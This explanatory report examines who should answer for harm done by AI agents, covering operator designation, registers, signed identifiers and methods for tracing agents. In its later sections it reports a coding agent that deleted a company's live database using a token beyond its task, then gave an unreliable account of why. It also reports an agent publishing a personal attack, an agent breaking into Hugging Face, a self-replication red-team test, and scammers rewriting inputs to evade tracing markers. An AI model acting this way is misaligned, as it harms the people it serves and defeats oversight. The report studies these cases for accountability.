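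On Bertolini's test, the integrator again looks like the best choice for the refund agent. It can insure all its shops together and add the cost to their subscriptions, while each shop would have to buy its own policy for a product it doesn't understand. The model developer could spread the cost even more widely, but it would have to price the risk of thousands of products it has never examined.

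In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law covering two kinds of operator. A "frontend operator" has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. A "backend operator" continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support, which also gives it some control over the risk. The shop would be the refund agent's frontend operator, and the integrator would be a backend operator. The model developer might well be a backend operator too, because the agent depends on its service for every step.

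The European Parliament's proposal would have made all operators of an AI system jointly and severally liable. Liability would have been strict for high-risk systems, while operators of other systems could have avoided liability by proving they were not at fault. The Commission instead published a narrower draft directive in 2022, mainly about evidence and the burden of proof, and withdrew it in 2025.

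The division between frontend and backend operators resembles Britain's division between the company that looks after a self-driving vehicle's software and the one that oversees its journeys. It describes the work more accurately than a single name does, but it may not change much for the customer whose bank details leaked. She can claim against any operator, but unless somebody tells her about the integrator, she will probably claim first against the shop, the smallest company in the chain, because it is the only one she knows about.

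### Responsibility that moves with autonomy

Interface would make the answer depend on how independently the agent works. It draws on British law on self-driving vehicles, under which the person in the car stops being responsible for the driving once the car drives itself. Interface's brief sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can use outside tools. At the lowest levels, an agent does a narrow job under close supervision, and its user remains largely liable. At level 5, it pursues open-ended goals with little human involvement, and most of the liability moves to developers. The brief's summary places the start of this shift at levels 3 and 4, but its main text leaves liability with users up to level 3.

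The refund agent's level of autonomy is hard to determine. It does one job with a handful of tools, which suggests a low level, but it also pays refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone, which suggests a higher one. If the shopkeeper raises the limit to $1,000, the agent becomes more autonomous and the shop has less control over each payment. Applying "less control, less liability" uncritically would then reward the shop for giving up a safeguard. Interface notes this danger and says that users should still have to take care in choosing and overseeing their agents. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet found a good way to measure an agent's autonomy.

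Interface defines "developer" to include everyone who builds the base model, supplies the software around it or otherwise shapes the agent, and would often hold them jointly responsible. British law, by contrast, requires each authorised vehicle to have a named self-driving entity, but Interface points out that no comparable authorisation system exists for agents. Interface's levels could help a court decide whether to look beyond the user, but the court would still have to choose between the integrator, the fine-tuner and the model developer.

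The levels could be more useful as an incentive. If developers faced a higher standard of care for level 5 agents, some would sell agents that ask for approval before spending money. Such an agent would have helped the man with the Davos sponsorship.

### A company run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company to answer for agents. To show why it is needed, they imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

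Identifiable people would own the proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI agents would manage it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Every act done with the A-corp's digital certificate would be traceable to its owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues call this link between an act and a person "thin" identity.

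They also want "thick" identity, which means sorting AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can deter the agents directly. They argue that agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything. An agent that manages an A-corp would therefore take precautions to avoid losing those resources in a lawsuit, and would be careful about which other agents it trusted. A-corps that failed to do this would eventually run out of money and disappear. The agents would not need to be conscious or care about the law for this to work.

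An A-corp for the refund agent would give the customer somebody to sue, an improvement on a collection of agents that vanish after an hour. Its ability to pay is much less certain. If the integrator set up an A-corp with $500, a customer who lost $5,000 would recover at most a tenth of it, unless she could show that the owners should have prevented the leak. The deterrent would also be weak, because an agent with only $500 to lose has little reason to be careful. The A-corp might then go out of business, as the theory predicts, but that wouldn't repay the customer. Requiring A-corps to hold minimum capital or insurance would help.

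Repair is a separate difficulty. An A-corp that rents its base model can't correct that model any more than the integrator could.

An ordinary company managed by people could also take on the role. It might act as operator for hundreds of small integrators, hold reserves on their behalf and negotiate with model developers for repairs. The Uniform Law Commission similarly suggested that an insurer might volunteer to be an automated driving provider. Such a company would have more bargaining power than a small integrator, but it would need a contractual right to inspect and stop each agent, because otherwise it would be paying for behaviour it couldn't influence.

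### Washington looks to the model developer

The EU's brand test points to the integrator. The main American proposals of 2026 focus on the company that trained the model, although the Trump administration would prefer to rely on existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm.

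Existing law leaves a court to decide who is liable after the harm and names no one in advance. Eastland found few precedents for harm done by agents. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable, so a victim would have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to the law to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, particularly for model developers.

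As Yao explains, California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. The law covers most of the companies behind the refund agent, but it doesn't determine which of them should pay.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would name the model developer. Its template bill for US states, which the institute summarises in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), treats the most powerful general-purpose models as products and their developers as the manufacturers. The bill covers models trained with 10²⁶ computing operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. The developer remains the manufacturer unless a third party changes the model substantially and in a way nobody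 could have foreseen. An ordinary retail fine-tune would probably not qualify as such a change, because developers expect customers to adapt their models.

The institute's main argument is that the developer alone controls the model's design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms, yet often uses contracts to pass the liability to smaller companies that can't test or repair the model. The bill would void such contracts. It would also rule out treating an AI model as a legal person, which is hard to reconcile with an A-corp managed by AI agents, even though the legal person there is the company.

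The institute's summary is confusing about who could be sued. It says that only frontier developers are liable, but also that distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on their contribution to the harm. A shop that read only the first statement might wrongly conclude that it couldn't be sued.

The control argument is strongest when the model is defective, for example if it regularly ignores an instruction to ask for approval. It is weaker for the leaked bank details, where the model, the fine-tune and the tools all worked as their makers intended. The customer would have to show that the model was defective, and the developer would reply that the integrator should have checked what the search tool returned. Her loss is also only financial, and US product liability mainly covers injury and property damage. If the integrator had used a smaller model,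 below the bill's threshold, the bill wouldn't apply.

In Congress, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are working on the SAFE AI Act. Their November outline includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

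Those powers might prevent some harm, but they would not compensate somebody like the customer whose bank details leaked. The bill is also only a draft and is aimed at the most advanced AI. Two other proposals in Congress deal with liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Dick Durbin's bill (2025) has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, so it does not rely on one company to answer for everything.

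Making the model developer liable seems right for catastrophic harm, such as an agent that attacks a power grid. Few integrators could pay for the damage, and only the developer could fix the cause if it lay in the model. For a wrong refund or a leaked email, the developer is too far removed from the shop using the agent. It would have to monitor every integrator closely or raise its prices to cover mistakes it can't prevent.

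### Whether any one party acts

Yao argues that an agent's harmful act does not belong to a single party, and that most discussion offers a false choice between blaming the person who gave the instruction and blaming the company that built the system. The harm often develops over many steps. A user gives a loosely worded instruction, the agent breaks it into smaller tasks and picks its tools, and the plan changes as results come in. Courts already have ways to divide responsibility for such harm, including joint and several liability, shares based on each party's fault, and claims for contribution between defendants.

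Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. If the user controlled each step, the agent was a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. If the user set a goal and left the method to the agent, the relationship is more like hiring a contractor, and it matters who controlled the method. If the agent departed from anything the user had endorsed, Yao compares it to an employee pursuing his own business, for which an employer is not normally liable. The claim would then tend to be against the developer, as the maker of a defective product.

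One incident can involve more than one of these. Yao describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had authorised it to write blog posts but had not reviewed this one before the agent published it. Calling the operator the sole author would be misleading, but calling the model developer the author would be just as misleading, since the operator chose to let the agent publish without supervision.

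This is a good objection to any law that treats the accountable operator as the only wrongdoer. If the law treated the integrator as having done everything, the fine-tuner and the model developer would have less reason to be careful. It is also a fair criticism of the self-driving comparison, because a car's driving system usually comes from a company that has tested the whole vehicle, while a refund agent depends on a shopkeeper's instructions and a search tool that somebody else wrote.

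But one operator can still be accountable when several companies share the blame. It can respond first by accepting the customer's complaint, preserving the logs, explaining what happened and, if the law requires it, paying before the companies settle their shares. A court can divide the blame afterwards, using Yao's method or another one. Joint and several liability already separates compensating the customer from dividing the blame.

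Naming an operator could make Yao's method easier to use. The method depends on a full record of the interaction, and the customer with the leaked bank details has only an email. She can't ask for the logs if she doesn't know who holds them. Yao's division between user and developer also does little to separate the model developer from the fine-tuner and the integrator, so somebody will need records from all three, and the integrator is in the best position to collect them.

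She may not need those records to begin a claim. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always have to look inside an AI system to assign liability. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. An email containing a stranger's bank details seems similar, at least as a reason to make the company that built the agent answer the claim.

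The reply works less well for punishment. An integrator that has compensated a customer can try to recover the money from the fine-tuner, but it can't pass on a finding that it broke the law. This is tolerable in traffic law because speeding fines are small and carry little stigma, but a data-protection fine can be ruinous. For agents, it would be fairer to make the operator the first party responsible for paying compensation and providing information, and to penalise it only for breaching its own duties, such as by losing the logs or leaving an agent running after learning of a fault.

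## Tying each running agent to its operator

Naming the integrator as operator helps the customer only if somebody can trace the email she received to the integrator. A car can be traced by its number plate, and under the model act the owner can't register an automated car without a provider. An agent has nowhere to put a plate, and nobody needs permission to start one. The integrator might also run forty copies of the refund agent on a busy afternoon and three at night, each running only for the length of one complaint. The simplest approach would be to designate the product once and have every copy carry the product's identifier.

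A public register, a signed identifier or a check by a company the agent has to deal with could each help identify the agent's operator, as a license plate helps identify a car's owner.

| Method | What goes in | Who checks it | Main cost | How an agent could run without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Operator's legal name, the agent's identifier, its purpose and limits | The registrar at entry, then anyone who looks it up | Running the register and keeping entries current | Its owner never applies, and nobody looks |
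| Signed identifier | Operator, permissions, expiry time, digital signature | The website or tool that receives the request | Issuing, protecting and cancelling keys | It logs in with a person's password |
| Payment network check | Operator's identity, spending limit | The network or a bank, before paying | Delayed and wrongly refused purchases | It does harm that involves no payment |
| App store check | Developer's identity, named operator | The store, before listing the agent | Reviewing each release | Its owner installs it from elsewhere |
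| Model vendor check | Customer's verified identity, named operator | The vendor, when it opens an account | Identity checks on every customer | It runs an open model on its owner's computer |
| Website check | Proof of the user's permission, a safety certificate | The website, at login | Building the check and certifying agents | It imitates a human visitor |

A register that nobody consults changes very little, so it would need at least one of the other checks to give it force.

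### A register and its gaps

The EU's AI Act already requires a company that provides a high-risk system for one of the Act's listed uses to enter itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that nothing in the database connects an entry to what the system does once it is running. The database also omits agents outside the listed uses, and those are probably the majority of agents. The customer with the leaked bank details could search it and find nothing about the refund agent.

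The same paper describes a broader proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, with three tiers modelled on company law. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration adds its function, the responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees money to pay claims, and a procedure for disputes. Companies that choose the standard tier get legal protections in return. This is a sensible way to attract volunteers, but somebody has to bear the cost of those protections. If they included a limit on damages, a customer might easily find the responsible company but recover less from it.

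A government could run the register or accredit an independent registrar. *Law at the Speed of AI* favors a registrar with no ties to the companies that make or use agents, so that the government doesn't have to rely on what those companies say about their own products. The paper proposes keeping names off the public record to protect privacy. This makes sense when the operator is an individual, but less sense when it is a company that has agreed to be accountable to strangers. The paper's design also risks dependence on one supplier because it uses protocols from the company Nooriam. A government that replaced the registry software would still rely on Nooriam for specifications and certification.

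The agents that most need an operator are the least likely to be on the register. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October experiment in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested whether an openly available model could copy itself across a network of eight machines. The team had made breaking in trivially easy, and the model reached every machine in four of five trials. Nobody registers copies like these, but the paper argues that such an agent still needs computing power, money or data from others, who can refuse to deal with it. How well this protection works depends on how many companies refuse.

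### A signature on each request

A signed identifier lets the recipient check who is behind a request as it arrives. Before the refund agent repays the $60, the integrator's server could issue it a token, a short digital message valid for perhaps ten minutes. The token would name the integrator and the shop and allow refunds of up to $100. The payment company would check the signature, expiry time and limit before paying, and would keep a copy of the token. Nobody could forge the token without the integrator's secret key.

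Many agents have no reliable link to their operator. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, says that users commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard for a website to distinguish the agent from its user. Other agents use long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, bound to the person or system operating it, and narrow permissions that soon expire.

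Much of the technology for tying an agent to its operator exists for agents inside a business. OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. Consumer agents are harder to tie to an operator because a website has little control over the identity of a stranger's agent. According to NIST, the FIDO standards group is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

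Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry proposal, notes that one agent can also act for many users at once. It would give each agent a short-lived, unique identity backed by verifiable claims. Each of the refund agent's identity tokens would have to name the right shop as well as the integrator, or one shop's refund could end up on another's account.

Even a perfect token doesn't by itself designate an accountable operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but can't establish who is legally responsible for it. The payment company would know that the request came from someone holding the integrator's key, but not that the integrator had agreed to answer for the agent, unless the token pointed to a register entry in which the integrator had accepted that role.

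Arbel and colleagues would give companies a strong reason to use signatures. The law would attribute an act to their proposed A-corp only if the act carried the A-corp's certificate. That could work well for contracts, because a conference organiser would insist on a certificate before selling a sponsorship to an agent. It wouldn't help with the leaked bank details, because the customer has no chance to insist on a certificate before a leak.

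Official work on identifiers is at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. The paper raised basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. It limited the first phase to agents inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a victim most needs to identify.

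The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference session about the feedback. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* (2026) reports that no single standard had been ratified by the middle of the year. In August, an intelligence official, Doug Cossa, said that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own agents, as PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports.

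### Who could turn an agent away

The state controls the roads, but private companies own most of the places where agents work. A marketplace can already block an agent, whether for safety or to protect its own business. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder may let an agent use her account.

The paper defines a delegation right as the account holder's authority to have an automated agent do what she may already do herself. She can withdraw the permission at any time, the agent acts as her representative, and it gets no powers that she lacks. The paper compares three arrangements using an economic model with a user, an agent company and a platform.

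If the platform decides whether to block an agent, it can protect its systems and other customers. But once a shop and the integrator have spent months fitting the refund agent to a marketplace, the marketplace can threaten to block it unless they pay. Expecting this, the shop and integrator invest too little in the first place. If the user decides, that threat weakens, but the agent company spends too little on safety because some of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform and on strangers.

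Zhang and Xu's third arrangement is certified delegation. An agent gets protected access if it meets verifiable requirements, including explicit permission from the user, a way to withdraw that permission, records for auditors, limits on the rate of requests and restraint in collecting data. The platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it can refuse an uncertified one. In their simulations, certified delegation reduced the economic losses of the other two arrangements. They chose the parameter values for illustration, so the results don't estimate the gain for any real platform. They also find that platform control may be better where privacy or system security matters most.

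Certification could give companies a reason to volunteer as operators. Under the model act, an automaker becomes a provider because its customers need to use the road, and an integrator might likewise become an operator so that its customers can use a marketplace. The certificate would have to require a named operator, though. In Zhang and Xu's scheme the agent acts under the user's identity, so without that requirement the marketplace would send complaints to the shop using the agent. The scheme also depends on certifiers who can measure an agent's risk, which may be harder than checking its paperwork.

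Gatekeepers differ in what they can block. A payment network could stop a wrong refund, but the leaked bank details went out through an email service and no money moved. An app store cannot control an agent that a shop reaches through a browser. Model vendors have the widest reach, because so many agents share the same three model families. If those vendors required each business customer to name an operator, much as a bank verifies who owns an account, they would cover most commercial agents at a modest cost. This requirement would also give a few large companies another way to exclude competitors, so they should have to accept any operator that meets the published conditions.

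### Tracing an agent with no identifier

Some agents will still carry no identifier or a false one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace an agent to the account that pays for its model. The victim sees what the agent did, and the model vendor's logs show which account made each request, but neither the victim nor the vendor has both pieces of information. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in a test. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

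The method works by planting something for the agent to read:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, sends the agent a message containing a distinctive marker, for example a made-up reference code.
2. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code appears in the vendor's logs.
3. The authorised body gives the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
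4. The vendor searches the sessions active in that window and finds the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or disclose the customer's name under legal process.

With the refund agent, the trail would lead to the integrator, which rents the model. The integrator's records would then identify the shop. The customer's original complaint might serve as the marker, since any passage works if it is long enough and appears in no other session in the window. The vendor would need to have kept the log.

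Reference codes work very well when the operator isn't hiding. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in conversations and in the server responses of a hacking exercise. Codes in web pages were less reliable, because agents often strip or summarise a page before the model reads it, but the best-placed visible codes survived more than 60% of the time when another language model extracted the page's content.

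A scammer can defeat this by rewriting every incoming message before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues therefore tried markers that depend on meaning, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech. Many people are angry on the phone, so the authorised body plants a secret combination drawn at random from a larger pool. The vendor's software then looks for sessions containing most of that combination. These are the results with five planted markers:

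| Test | Markers needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

In targeted rewriting, a scammer who knows the whole pool of possible markers alters each one he finds. This nearly defeats the method in conversations. With nine markers, however, the vendor still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which would probably make a scam agent worse at its job. The scammer could instead ignore any conversation with too many possible markers, but in one test that would have meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations too.

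If 100,000 conversations were active during the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 false matches alongside the real one. A stricter setting with nine markers cut the rate to 0.2%, which would still produce 200, and it found only 79% of the marked conversations. The vendor can use the matches as a shortlist to investigate, but it shouldn't suspend anyone on that evidence alone. The tests may also overstate the method's accuracy because the conversations were synthetic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the software more text to analyze.

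Tracing is therefore good enough to find a careless integrator and useful against a determined scammer. But it works only if the vendor cooperates and the agent reads what the authorised body plants. It can't find an operator who runs the model on their own machines, and it may not identify one who opened an account under a false name.

### When an agent hires other agents

Suppose the refund agent can't tell whether the kettle broke in transit, so it hires a courier company's claims agent. The claims agent hires a third company's agent to examine the customer's photograph. Nobody at the integrator chose this third agent or knew it existed. It posts the photograph, with the customer's address visible on the parcel, to a public website.

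In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that existing law assumes somebody chose the parts in advance. The component parts doctrine deals with suppliers whose parts go into a planned product, but here the agents assembled the product while it was running. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the customer would find it nearly impossible to show whose agent caused the harm.

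Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, its instructions and its output. Each agent would also carry a verifiable identity. Legislators would then choose a rule for dividing liability. One of Srinivasan's options is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless the developer can show otherwise.

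That presumption fits an accountable operator well. The customer would start with the integrator, which would use the handoff records to identify the others. The integrator decided to let its agent hire help, and it could have restricted the agent to companies with a designated operator. If it lets the agent hire companies without one, it should answer for them as if they were its own, even if it has never heard of them.

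Tokens can enforce part of this. NIST mentions work on "transaction tokens", which carry permissions along a chain of agents and reduce them at each step. The refund agent, with its $100 limit, couldn't authorise a helper to spend $200. *Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes recording each sub-agent as a child entry under the agent that created it, so that the link remains after the sub-agent has gone. This suits copies that the integrator starts itself. The courier's agent already has an operator, and a second parent would be confusing, so it would be better to link the two entries.

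Smaller permissions wouldn't have protected the photograph, though. The third agent needed to see the picture to do its work, and it spent nothing.

### An agent built at home

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that a person can set up as an agent on her home computer and connect to her accounts. Nobody sells her the finished agent. Its programmers don't know she is using it, and the model vendor didn't choose its tools, so no company has a reason to volunteer as its operator.

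The model act would keep a car like this from driving itself on public roads, but a state can't see what software people run at home. NIST notes that agents on local machines are hard to manage through a central list and often use their owner's account. A website's records then show the owner and not the agent. This makes the owner easy to find, but the records may suggest that the owner did something they knew nothing about.

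The simplest rule would make the person who runs the agent its operator unless a company agrees to take over. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a similar idea in a Vietnamese draft law, which would extend electronic identity to software and allow each program to be linked to its owner or lawful manager. The owner chose the agent, gave it her passwords and can switch it off. But she probably can't repair it or pay for serious harm, so her role as operator would involve little more than receiving complaints.

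A company might take the role for a fee. A security firm, for example, might do so if she ran the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer that limits what the agent can reach. Otherwise, gatekeepers could let her agent prepare actions but require her to approve them, much as the model act lets a person drive an undesignated car. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading, so it would be better to require approval only for payments, contracts and the release of other people's data. Banning all home-built agents would be excessive and would mainly benefit the large companies that sell finished ones.

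If the operator also runs the model at home, neither a vendor check nor Chocron and colleagues' method works. Investigators would have to follow payments and network records, as they do with human offenders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual cases, but each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations.

### A new model overnight

An agent can also become a different product without changing its name. Suppose the model developer replaces the refund agent's model overnight. The instructions, tools and branding stay the same, but the agent now interprets "damaged" more broadly and approves refunds it would have refused the day before.

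*Law at the Speed of AI* addresses a similar problem in military systems by proposing a register entry tied to the system's state at its legal review. Officials would verify that state again at set points, and an unauthorised update would be grounds for revocation. This is reasonable for a weapon, which can be kept out of use until the matter is resolved. But if the same rule automatically ended operator designations, a model update could leave a thousand integrators' agents without an operator at once. Some agents would stop, and others would keep running with nobody accountable for them, just when mistakes were most likely.

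The operator's responsibility should therefore continue through a model change, while its permission to keep the agent running could depend on new checks. The checks should become stricter as the change gets larger:

- If the vendor updates the model, the operator reruns its tests and records the new version within a few days.
- If the operator switches to another vendor's model, adds a tool or raises the refund limit from $100 to $1,000, it completes the tests before the changed agent goes live.
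- If another company takes over or the agent gets a new purpose, such as sorting job applications, somebody makes a new designation.

An agent's powers matter here as much as its model. Booth and colleagues ask whether permissions can change automatically when an agent gains access to new tools, and NIST has so far published no answer. An integrator that rents whatever version of a model the vendor currently offers may not notice an update. A token that included the model's version would show the change to the integrator and to every website that checked the token.

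Short-lived tokens would also make it easier to end a designation. If the integrator gave notice that it was withdrawing, its server would stop issuing tokens, and every copy of the agent would lose access within minutes. With a long-lived key, a forgotten copy could keep paying refunds for months after its operator withdrew.

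## What the operator can stop and correct by itself

Cancelling an agent's tokens stops every copy within minutes, but it doesn't fix the fault. If the integrator switches the refund agent back on unchanged, the same leak may happen to the next two customers who share a name. An accountable operator therefore has to repair the agent as well as stop it, but the integrator built only some of the agent's parts.

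### The steps of a repair

For the email that gave one customer another's bank details, a full repair has seven steps:

1. Notice: somebody tells the integrator about the email, or its own checks pick it up.
2. Stop: the integrator pauses the agent, or at least its outgoing email.
3. Find the cause: it works out how a second customer's record got into the message.
4. Correct: somebody changes the part, or the connection between parts, that let this happen.
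5. Test: the integrator runs old complaints through the changed agent, including the one that went wrong.
6. Release: the change goes into every running copy.
7. Confirm: the integrator watches real refunds to see that the leaks have ended and that nothing else has broken.

The table gives the steps that the integrator can take without another company's help, depending on where the fault is.

| Where the fault is | Notice | Stop | Find the cause | Correct | Test | Release | Confirm |
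|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instructions and orchestration code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment and email tools | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Hosting | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| The shop's settings and records | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

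The integrator can nearly always stop the agent, because every action passes through its code. The exception is hosting, because a thief who has copied the integrator's keys from the cloud company can keep using them after the agent is off.

Correcting is much harder. The integrator can rewrite its own instructions and code, but it can't retrain a rented model or alter the payment company's software. It can only work around their faults. If the model tends to approve refunds for undamaged goods, the integrator can require a photograph, send doubtful cases to the shopkeeper or rent a different model. Switching models would mean buying a new fine-tune or doing without one, because a fine-tune works only on the base model it modified. If the payment tool sometimes reports that a refund has failed when it has gone through, the integrator's code can check the account before trying again.

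These workarounds protect only the integrator's own customers, and the fault returns if somebody later removes the workaround without remembering why it was there.

IMDA's working group drew up a similar table to help decide what reasonable care would require of each company in its case about Alice's assistant. The table lists what the system provider, here the integrator, controls: the orchestration, the added instructions, the order of tasks, the choice of tools, security, access limits and features for human approval. In Alice's case, the provider would have had to test whether the agent followed instructions and avoided illegal acts, and add safeguards if the results were poor.

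The group's longer annex is less reliable on what the system provider can't control. It lists only how the deployer uses the agent and the quality of the deployer's data, leaving out the model and other companies' tools. Yet the same annex says that a company running the orchestration for clients can't change the model's underlying behaviour, which is just as true of an integrator that rents its model. The annex is a working document, not the group's final position, but a legislator who copied it would expect the integrator to make repairs it can't make.

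*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* is more optimistic about the integrator's power, because the model only returns text and the coordinating code doesn't have to act on it. If a supplier proves untrustworthy, the integrator can also monitor it more closely or switch to another. This is a good argument about stopping, but the code can refuse a bad reply only if it can detect that the reply is bad. It will treat an email containing two customers' details like any other refund email unless a programmer has written a check for a second name.

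### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and customer-record software for car-rental firms. *Cursor*, the AI Incident Database's page on incidents involving the agent's maker, dates the deletion to 24 April. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied its model (Claude Opus 4.6), Railway hosted the database, and PocketOS was the deployer.

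In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's live data. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a set of login details failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would let it do so and, in an unrelated file, found an API token (a password for programs) that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. The agent then sent Railway a single command, which Crane says deleted the live data and the volume's backups in nine seconds.

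Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the command came with a valid token, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that Railway's API deleted the volume at once. The rest depends mainly on Crane's word, including the job he had given the agent, the safety rules he had set, the purpose of the token and the harm to his customers. Abdelwahab also says that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway may have taken that from Crane.

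The "confession" in Crane's title is weak evidence. After the deletion, he asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. A language model can write a plausible explanation of an earlier action even when the explanation is false. IMDA's group gave a similar warning even about the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A log of the files the agent opened and the commands it ran would be better evidence.

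The rule quoted in the confession forbids destructive "git" commands, and git is a program for tracking versions of code. Read literally, the rule didn't cover deleting a database on Railway, so an agent could have obeyed it and still wiped the data.

Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that each one gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Customers can therefore limit where an ordinary token works, but Abdelwahab describes no way to limit it to a type of action, such as managing web addresses. Only the separate login for outside apps has permissions that detailed. A token limited to the right project might still have deleted the database.

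The other disagreement is about backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster copies off-site and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway did recover the data, which supports Abdelwahab's account. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. But by Crane's account, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible more than thirty hours after the deletion, so the off-site copies were little help to his company when it was deciding what to tell its customers on Saturday morning.

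Each of the four companies could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

| Company | What it could have done beforehand | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept the token out of the agent's reach; kept a recent backup with another company | Ran on a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the rest |
| Cursor | Required a person's approval before any command that deletes stored data | No change announced by the time Tom's Hardware reported the recovery |
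| Anthropic | Trained the model to stop and ask when login details fail | No change announced by then |
| Railway | Delayed deletions through its API; made narrow tokens the easy choice | Made those deletions reversible for 48 hours, delayed deletion of the backups too, and promised to review how customers create tokens |

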